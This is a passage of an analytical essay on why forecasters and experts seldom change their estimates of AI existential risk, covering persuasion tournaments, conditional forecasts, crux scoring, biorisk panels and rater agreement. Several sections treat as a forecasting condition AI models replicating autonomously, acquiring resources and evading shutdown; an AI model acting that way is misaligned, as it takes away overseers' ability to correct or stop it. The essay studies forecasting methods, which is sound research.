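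The tournament may have had the wrong experts. One superforecaster didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought superforecasters were probably more persuasive because they had more practice at turning general knowledge into probabilities. Experts were also much more likely to drop out. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusual, since few academics would spend dozens of hours debating existential risk with strangers. The commenter guesses that those who stayed were especially open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

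Drop-out on this scale could have moved the experts' median without anyone changing their mind. It also left the superforecasters in the majority on most questions. But a lack of suitable experts can't fully explain why the sceptics weren't persuaded, because the adversarial collaboration recruited experts who knew the case for AI risk well, and they didn't persuade the sceptics either. The sceptics did have some reason not to update, since the organisers had chosen these experts because they were worried, and their agreement with each other was therefore weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

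### Arguments the panelists already knew

Perhaps the forecasters didn't update because they already knew each other's arguments. The participants' accounts conflict on how much was new. The expert who persuaded teammates had evidently told them something they didn't know. But the superforecaster found that the discussion reached "drastically diminishing returns" after a couple of weeks, and that other teams rarely thought of anything important that the superforecaster's own team had missed.

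Both could be right, because people who work on AI differ greatly in how much of the case for AI risk they have heard. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The other 79% could have heard a new argument by talking with someone worried about AI risk.

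If prior knowledge keeps people from changing their minds, the same arguments should move newcomers more than people who know the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. At Harvard in March 2026, he spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

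Of the roughly 180 people at the event, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after it. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range.

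| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the topic before. The newcomers' initial estimates were not significantly different from those of people who knew more, so the newcomers' estimates didn't rise more just because they started lower.

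The pattern is what you would expect if well-informed people had already taken the arguments into account. The bottom row adds little, because it depends on two self-described experts who moved down. Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of a downward trend among experts. Their method would give the same ratio for a coin that landed tails twice, because it compares an even chance with whichever probability fits the data best. Here the best fit is a 100% chance of moving down, which makes two downward moves certain, while an even chance makes them 25% likely.

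The newcomers' revisions are harder to interpret than they look in the table, because no comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk. After listening to a speaker for an hour, people may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey, and newcomers may feel it most because they have less prior knowledge to weigh against the talk. The audience was also far from sceptical before the event. Its median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the talk would have persuaded the kind of person who joined the sceptics' camp.

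It is also unclear how far the newcomers should have moved. Anyone who had read the book's title could predict the speaker's side, so only a better case than they expected should have raised their estimate. Nine of the 15 people with a little familiarity raised their estimates and none lowered them. Perhaps the talk was better than they had expected, or perhaps they didn't allow for having heard mainly one side. Repeating the event with a sceptical speaker would help to distinguish these explanations, because people who don't allow for one-sidedness would lower their estimates about as readily as they raised them.

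Confidence also rose, by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale and by 0.8 among people with a little familiarity. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs. But Schultze and colleagues found that people can become more confident even after seeing advice that contains no information.

### Different starting points

The forecasters may have kept their forecasts because they already knew the arguments, but that doesn't explain why they were so far apart to begin with. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the worried camp's median odds of a catastrophe were still about 200 times the sceptics'. The two camps may have started from very different priors.

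Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The worried camp started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Both are kinds of base rate, and there is no agreed way to choose between them for an event that has never happened.

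The camps agreed more about AI's capabilities than people often assume. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried camp's median was 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried camp's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worried camp put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. This gap is smaller partly because the period is longer and partly because the definition is wider.

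*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the premises behind views on AI risk into types, such as factual claims, forecasts and causal claims. On existential risk, factual claims made up 39% of all premises but only 19% of those at the root of a disagreement. Causal claims made up 29% of all premises and 40% of those at the root. If disagreements rarely start from facts, panelists won't resolve many of them by exchanging facts.

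Forecasters in the tournament who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Evidence about AI can't easily explain why someone is more worried about nuclear war. A general sense of how fragile the world is would explain both worries, and an argument about AI wouldn't do much to change that sense.

The camps also applied different burdens of proof. The worried camp was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much with forecasting. The sceptics said they would update if AI systems demonstrated dangerous capabilities in the real world. If so, two months of theoretical argument was unlikely to move them, and their unchanged estimates don't show that they would resist better evidence.

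If the sceptics distrust long theoretical arguments on every subject, they are discounting that kind of argument, whereas distrusting only those with alarming conclusions about AI would mean they are filtering arguments by their conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute would like to find out whether the difference between the camps persists in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. Answering the first question would distinguish discounting from filtering fairly well. Organisers could give both camps multi-step arguments for both reassuring and alarming conclusions, and see whether the sceptics doubted them equally.

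Part of the gap may come from how the questions defined existential catastrophe. The collaboration counted an outcome only if humanity went extinct or if, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI systems hold all the power while billions of people live on would not count. One reader who shared many of the worried camp's views objected to the focus on extinction in parts of the report, because they thought an extremely bad outcome of some kind might be five times as likely as extinction.

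The format of the answer can matter even more. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom already had views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. But even a small fraction of the effect would be larger than either camp's revisions over eight weeks.

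### A search for confirming evidence

Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that the tournament's participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Their lack of movement would be more puzzling if they had been Bayesians weighing scarce clues about the distant future. The prospect of embarrassment limits this habit on short-range questions, where events soon show who was wrong, but not on forecasts made in 2022 about 2100.

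They cite two findings in support. The strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. The same people also overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding is consistent with filtering, but different priors would produce it too, even without any filtering. Suppose two panelists make identical forecasts about the next three years of AI progress, and both give a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2100. One thinks such AI would have a 20% chance of causing extinction, and the other thinks 0.2%. Their forecasts for extinction by 2100 will then be 18% and 0.18%.

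Discounting evidence could also produce agreement on short-range questions and disagreement on long-range ones. If one panelist starts at 1% and another at 20% on a short-range question, and both see ten independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 4, they will reach 91% and 99.6% even if they halve the weight of each finding, and will look as if they agree. On a long-range question with hardly any evidence, they will stay near 1% and 20%. Starting points matter most where evidence is scarce, however people weigh it.

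Whether disagreement grows with the time horizon also depends on the scale. The AI experts' median probability of extinction is 0.02 percentage points higher than the superforecasters' for 2030 and 2.6 points higher for 2100. But the experts' odds are about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and only eight times for 2100, so by that measure the groups disagreed most about the near future. Probabilities as low as 0.0001% may not mean much, and Karger and colleagues compare the most worried forecasters with others, not all experts with all superforecasters. Even so, a test of whether forecasts become more extreme at long range should give the same answer on both scales before anyone relies on it.

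The second finding, that the most worried forecasters overestimated others' worry, looks more like a bias, though some of it could be reasonable. In the earlier example of the hacking tests, a panelist whose test the model passed should expect another panelist's forecast to average 13.5%, while one whose test the model failed should expect 8.8%. Each uses their own evidence to predict what others have seen, so the more worried panelist is right to expect more worry in others.

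This excuse weakens as people see more of each other's forecasts, and after four months the participants had seen many. But each had dealt with only a small part of the tournament, and some of the most worried may have spent much of their time among people who shared their concerns. Knowing each other seems to have helped the superforecasters. They predicted others' views better than the experts did, but Hadshar notes that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small social group and often discuss forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' views.

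Even without any filtering, an overestimate of this kind could keep people from changing their forecasts. A forecaster at 20% who thinks most others are at 10% will see less reason to change than one who knows most are below 1%.

One finding from the adversarial collaboration fits the search for confirmation a little better. In both camps, one of the most informative cruxes was whether participants' own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. So participants expected to learn a lot from a change of mind within their camp, although they had learned little from 11 people in the other one. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to treat such a change as a sign of surprising new information than to just follow their friends. That is sensible if you trust your peers' reasoning, but if you trust only people who already agree with you, it has much the same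 effect as filtering.

Neither project tested people with matched findings for and against their views, so neither can establish whether participants filtered evidence to fit those views. The best evidence against strong filtering may be that three worried participants lowered their estimates after GPT-4 came out. Many people found the model alarming, and someone determined to confirm a fear of AI could easily have done the same, but these three gave more weight to the response from policymakers and the public.

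## Conditional forecasts and whether experts keep to them

If panelists say in advance how they would respond to an event, organisers can later compare that with the panelists' actual response. To do this, they usually ask for three numbers: the probability of a catastrophe, the probability of some earlier event, and the probability of the catastrophe if that event happens.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does, she would put the risk of catastrophe at 28%. Alice has committed herself to moving from 20% to 28% if she learns that this has happened and learns nothing else relevant. Her odds would rise from 0.25 to 0.39, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for the event.

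### The coherence check

Alice's three numbers also determine what she should think if the event doesn't happen, because her two conditional forecasts must average back to her unconditional one:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if it happens) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if it doesn't)

This is the martingale property again, applied to a single event. For Alice, 20% = 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7%, so she should drop to 15.7% if 2030 passes without the event. If she said she would stay at 20% in that case, her forecasts would average 22.8%, so she would have to change at least one of her numbers.

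Rosenberg and colleagues asked for only the first three numbers in their adversarial collaboration and calculated the fourth. The conditional forecasts therefore automatically average back to the original forecast, and the check can catch only impossible answers. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% gives an event a 20% chance and says it would raise the risk to 1%. The event would then contribute 20% of 1%, or 0.2%, which is twice the sceptic's total, so the risk without the event would have to be negative. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever moving to 1%.

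Organisers have to run the check on each person separately. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that a panel of top superforecasters would, in 2030, be over 90% confident that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100. The sceptics' median risk was 0.75% if that happened and 0.19% if it didn't. Weighted by the 20% chance, those figures average about 0.30%, three times the sceptics' median unconditional forecast, but each median may come from a different person. Timing also matters, because participants changed their unconditional forecasts during the project. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data therefore include each participant's unconditional forecast alongside every crux.

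### Scoring a crux

The institute scores cruxes in two ways. The value of information is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use, it works out as:

value of information = P(event) × D(if it happens) + P(no event) × D(if it doesn't)

D measures how far the new probability, q, is from the current one, p:

D = q × log₁₀(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₁₀((1 − q)/(1 − p))

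For Alice, D is 0.0080 if the event happens and 0.0027 if it doesn't, which gives a value of information of 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe would have a value of 0.217, the maximum possible. Her crux has about 2% of that value, which would still have ranked it among the best cruxes for the worried camp.

The value of discrimination is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by what each person would gain in forecasting score by adopting the other's view, if the other is right. For two people at a and b, this comes to:

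disagreement = (a − b) × log₁₀(odds of a / odds of b)

The value of discrimination is two people's disagreement today minus their expected disagreement once they know the answer to a question. A negative value means they should expect to disagree more after learning the answer.

The collaboration's strongest crux for bringing the camps together was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise strategies for replicating autonomously, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". The median pair on this crux were participants with the aliases Blake and Yael.

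| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if there is a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if there isn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two outcomes using the geometric mean of the pair's odds of a finding, which gives a probability of 22.17%. The disagreement is 0.493 now, and would be 0.696 after a finding and 0.401 without one. The weighted average of the two possible values is 0.466, so resolving the crux should reduce the disagreement by 5.35% on average.

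The paper translates this into a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, simply by taking 5.35% off the original gap. Weighting the gaps in the table instead gives 21.7 points, a fall of 4.6%.

Even this narrowing depends on whose forecast of the crux is right. Yael can't expect her own estimate to move on average, and Blake's hardly moves. The expected gap therefore stays at 22.7 points if the chance of a finding is 31.5%, as Yael believes, but falls to 20.9 if it is 15%, as Blake believes. So almost all of the expected narrowing comes from assuming that Yael has overestimated the chance of a finding.

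### What would change the two camps' minds

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and an hour on each of four, including a second version of the METR question. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find such questions, and ended up with 75.

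The table gives the medians for some of the collaboration's cruxes. For comparison, the sceptics' median risk estimate at the start was 0.1% and the worried camp's was 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance | Worried: risk if it happens | Disagreement removed, median pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three capabilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% | 5.35% |
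| Major powers at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% | 2.11% |
| Computing needed for a top result falls 100-fold in a month | 2% | 0.3% | 15% | 32% | 1.43% |
| Experts chosen by the worried camp confirm a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% | −1.95% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% | −10.33% |

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

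The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, while the next best question was the best crux for only seven. A positive finding by METR would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but that sceptic thought it had only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence comes from the opposite result, because the median worried participant would drop to 22.8% if METR found nothing.

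Some in the worried camp thought a finding would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others thought it would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators were good enough to catch such behaviour.

The last crux in the table would probably widen the gap between the camps. Riley, who is worried, started with a risk forecast of 30%, which would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, started at 0.0000001% and wouldn't move either way. She gave the researchers a 1% chance of changing their minds. Riley and Claire's combined forecast is about 5%, so the researchers probably won't change their minds, and Riley will become more worried.

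Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp, including whether US economic growth would average 4% and whether the government would require testing of AI models. Even when Rosenberg and colleagues picked the best crux for each individual, its median value was only 5.3% of the maximum in the worried camp and 9.5% among the sceptics.

These figures aren't an upper limit on what could happen by 2030. Nobody gave forecasts conditional on several events at once, and three surprises together might matter far more than any one alone. There may also have been better questions that nobody thought of. But the sceptics and the worried camp evidently didn't expect the next few years to settle their argument.

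### When a hypothetical capability arrived early

In a biological risk study published in 2025, experts gave conditional forecasts about a capability that AI reached in the months after the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters on the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

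The median expert forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists by early 2026 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at fixing failed experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to reach that level until after 2030.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers then tested models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best of five teams of virologists by April 2025. If the experts had kept to their conditional forecasts and learned nothing else, their median forecast should have risen fivefold.

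The institute's summary reports no second survey of these experts, so we don't know whether it did. The nearest evidence comes from another panel. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The institute began planning this survey in August 2025. The respondents' median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was also 0.3%, although AI had already passed the virology test. Their question was slightly broader than the first panel's, because an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage would count even if it killed fewer people.

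The second panel hadn't made a commitment, so this doesn't show that anyone broke one. Some of its members may not have heard about o3's result, and others may have believed that safeguards were improving. In the first study, experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI helped half of all non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if there were also strong safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders.

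The condition may also have meant more to the experts when it was hypothetical. Someone who expects AI to reach a level after 2030, and is asked to imagine it doing so in early 2026, will probably imagine AI advancing quickly in every way. But the actual result, when it arrives, is only a test score. Experts could then say they had been thinking of a more capable system, and it would be hard to tell whether that was true or an excuse.

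### The same forecasters before and after a trial

Parry and colleagues did go back to their own panel. The forecasters had first predicted the results of a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three core tasks. The actual results were 6.6% and 5.2%.

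Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their forecasts of a large outbreak changed as follows:

| | Lowered | Unchanged | Raised | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 65 | 26 | 30 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The 15 who predicted the trial best | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.10% |

These medians come from the same people, so drop-out can't explain the change. It might have if each median had included everyone who answered that survey. A footnote implies that the first-survey median was 0.2% for all 77 forecasters and 0.3% for the 65 who returned, a difference as large as the later revision. The main text, however, gives 0.3% for the full sample.

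The forecasters moved in the direction they had said they would, though perhaps not as far. For a repeat of the trial with newer models, the median forecast was a 0.7% risk if 25% of novices with language models succeeded and 0.3% if only 5% did. Based on those forecasts, a drop from 27% to 5% might have cut the risk estimate by more than half, but the median fell by only a third. The comparison is rough because the hypothetical trial used newer models. A better test would compare each forecaster's conditional forecast with their own later answer.

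A small revision may have been right anyway. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was strong evidence against a 27% success rate among novices, but weak evidence about whether the models helped at all.

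More oddly, the best predictors revised about as often as everyone else. Forty percent of these 15 people lowered their forecasts of an outbreak, as did 40% of the other 50. If surprise at the trial had driven the revisions, the best predictors should have revised less, because they were the least surprised. But the group is small enough that this could be chance, and even the best predictors may have expected more from the models than the trial showed.

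Another explanation is that the forecasters were responding to each other. Parry and colleagues showed them the panel's forecasts along with the trial results, and say both may have contributed to the much narrower range of answers in the second survey. They could have separated the two effects by telling everyone the results but showing the panel's forecasts to only a random half.

### What the 2022 forecasters got wrong about AI

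By mid-2025, some of the persuasion tournament's short-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that forecasters in 2022 had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
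| Result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of about 65. But rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, so most of the evidence they provide is the same and the real ratio must be far smaller.

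Being right about AI benchmarks also doesn't show that the experts had better judgment about technology in general. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air too, and on those questions they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts' success on AI benchmarks may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress.

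The tournament's short-term results can't show whether the sceptics should have become more worried about extinction after these misses. The results measure the accuracy of forecasts from 2022 and don't include what the same people thought about extinction afterwards. The institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk.

The later collaboration at least shows how some sceptics would have said they would respond to such a result. For the median sceptic, a question about whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 had no value of information. The worried camp's median risk was slightly lower if AI did so, at 20%, than if it didn't, at about 24%. A sceptic who didn't change their risk forecast after the Olympiad result may have been wrong about how AI would develop, but was not breaking an earlier commitment to update.

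Still, forecasters who repeatedly miss in the same direction should start correcting for it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had again underestimated the pace of AI progress over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts had too, though by less.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and other groups, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* says the project will run for three years. The project can therefore follow the same people through a period of rapid change in AI, which a panel that meets for a few weeks can't do.

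In April and May 2026, the panel repeated a question from its first wave, which had run in the summer of 2025. Panelists spread their probabilities over a ten-level scale for how much AI will affect society by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the change for people who answered both times:

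| Group | Average level in 2025 | Average level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The comparison used the same 264 experts and superforecasters each time, so changes in who took part don't explain why the averages changed. Regression to the mean isn't a good explanation either, because the institute didn't group people by their first answers.

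Average changes were small, but about 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. Some of those who moved furthest may have answered inconsistently, since few people would remember after nine months how they had divided their probabilities.

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17, because the superforecasters moved further. In the adversarial collaboration, eight weeks of argument closed a much smaller share of the gap. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the first concerns AI's impact and the second concerns extinction. But nine months of news seems to have brought these groups closer together on AI's impact without an organised debate.

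They may still have learned from each other, since the institute publishes the panel's forecasts and a superforecaster could have read the experts' views before answering again. The forecasters also didn't commit in 2025 to changing their answers after particular events. The repeated question therefore shows that people changed their forecasts, but not whether they changed them as much as they would have said they should.

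The panel was too cautious again in the same survey. Panelists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours.

In the next wave, panelists gave conditional forecasts about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The figures for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%.

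The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's unconditional medians as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If progress could only be slow or rapid, a roughly one-in-four chance of rapid progress would make each pair of conditional forecasts average to the matching unconditional one. This consistency is reassuring, but progress could also fall in between, and individual experts' forecasts may be inconsistent even if the medians are not.

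An earlier answer about rapid progress could easily be misused in such a check. In the first wave, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. This is a forecast of other people's opinions, so it can't serve as the missing probability. An expert could be certain that the world will fall short of the scenario and still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree. The institute originally reported the figure as a plain probability and changed the wording after readers objected.

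### When the event is not quite the one in the question

A conditional forecast commits a panelist only if everyone can agree on whether the event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly afterward, on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count, because the models had already been released. A panelist who had promised to update if governments began restricting AI could reasonably have updated anyway, or could have cited the wording as a reason not to.

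The METR crux is even more open to interpretation. Replicating autonomously could mean starting another copy on a rented server or breaking into a secure computing centre. One worried participant said their forecast varied "massively" with what would count as resisting shutdown, and a sceptic thought a positive result might be a "Yes, but only barely". Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with the suggestion that people may imagine different versions of an event depending on how dangerous they already think AI is. If so, people can begin filtering evidence through their existing views when they make their forecasts, before the evidence exists.

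Opinions determine how some questions are resolved. The longitudinal panel will count artificial general intelligence (AGI) as having arrived when most of its members agree that it exists. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists.

An event is also evidence about other things that have happened. A panelist who thinks strict AI regulations reduce risk might still become more worried if the US passed them, because Congress would probably have acted only after something alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their question could mean either "what effect would this have?" or "what would this tell you about the world?" Most participants seem to have answered the second. One said they would lower their estimate to perhaps 25% after a year of 15% economic growth, since humanity would have lived through a year with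 extremely powerful AI.

By the time a crux resolves, panelists will have learned many other things. A sceptic who promised to go from 0.1% to 1% after a METR finding might see the finding in 2029, along with a new treaty and a reliable method of controlling AI systems, and stay at 0.1% for good reasons. Another sceptic might reach 1% in 2027 because of a serious accident, before METR has found anything, and have little reason to move again after the finding. To check either promise fairly, organisers would have to ask for new conditional forecasts every few months and survey the same people again as soon as the event happened.

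## Panels of evaluators and red-teamers

Evaluators judge something that already exists, such as a chatbot's reply, a test result or the transcript of an attack, whereas forecasters estimate what AI might do in future. Red-teamers carry out the attacks. They try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness before others exploit it.

Developers usually want one verdict on each item, so organisers have to reconcile the evaluators' scores. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, uses a typical procedure for its first two stages of labelling. Two annotators label each item, then discuss any disagreement. If they still can't agree, a senior researcher decides. The final label doesn't show whether an annotator who changed position was persuaded or just gave in.

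### Agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people who judge the same items give the same answers. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree, but that can be high by luck. Suppose two evaluators each say that 80 out of 100 attacks succeeded. Even if they had picked their 80 at random, they would agree on about 68 attacks (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

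kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 84 attacks, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use an intraclass correlation. In its simplest form, it is:

correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + variance among the ratings of one item)

This is close to 1 if scores differ mainly because the items differ, and close to 0 if they differ mainly because the raters differ.

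These measures are most useful when the raters work independently. If two evaluators rate an attack's severity at 2 and 8, then talk and settle on 5, they agree perfectly, whether or not 5 is right. Even independent raters can agree on a wrong answer. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety into categories and agreed on 511. The first author's check of those 511 against the guidelines changed 120 labels. The same two annotators reviewed every post while they could see a proposed label, so the paper treats only the first-round kappa as agreement between independent annotators.

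Experienced raters may also agree because they share habits that aren't in the written guidelines. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators all gave the same answer about whether a text was stigmatising on 62% of items. In the next round, a new annotator joined two of them, and three-way agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of items, while the other two found it in 30% and 25%. Shared habits could explain the drop, though the newcomer may also have been a poor judge.

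### Score changes at ICLR

The best data on how scores change after discussion come from scientific peer review. In 2025, about four reviewers scored each paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The authors then wrote a rebuttal, and the reviewers could change their scores after reading it and talking to each other. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) compares scores from before and after this stage for papers that reached a decision.

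In 2025, reviewers left 69% of ratings unchanged, raised 30% and lowered 1.5%. Those who had started below their colleagues were the most likely to move:

| First rating compared with the paper's other ratings | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 points below | 51% | 0.6% |
| About 1 point below | 40% | 0.8% |
| Level | 35% | 1.1% |
| About 1 point above | 22% | 1.6% |
| At least 2.5 points above | 1.5% | 5.1% |

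Regression to the mean can't be the main reason, because it would lower high ratings about as readily as it raised low ones.

The correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33, mostly because some papers' scores moved further from the rest rather than because reviewers of the same paper moved closer together. The variance between papers rose from 0.37 to 0.90, while the variance among a paper's reviews fell only from 2.12 to 1.81. If only the variance among a paper's reviews had changed, the correlation would have reached just 0.17.

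Arbuzov and colleagues found nearly all of the increase in agreement among ICLR reviewers when they used final ratings for accepted papers and initial ratings for rejected ones. When they did the reverse, agreement hardly changed. The records don't show whether reviewers raised their scores because a paper was clearly heading for acceptance or whether the higher scores led to the acceptance.

Reviewers raise 20 ratings for every one they lower, which is also hard to interpret. A rebuttal argues only in the paper's favour, so an honest reviewer who changes their mind will usually move up. But reviewers know the rebuttal will be one-sided before they read it. By the martingale property, they should raise their score only if the rebuttal is better than they expected, and lower it if the authors have no good answer to a serious criticism. On this view, the reviewers were too easily impressed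 by the rebuttals.

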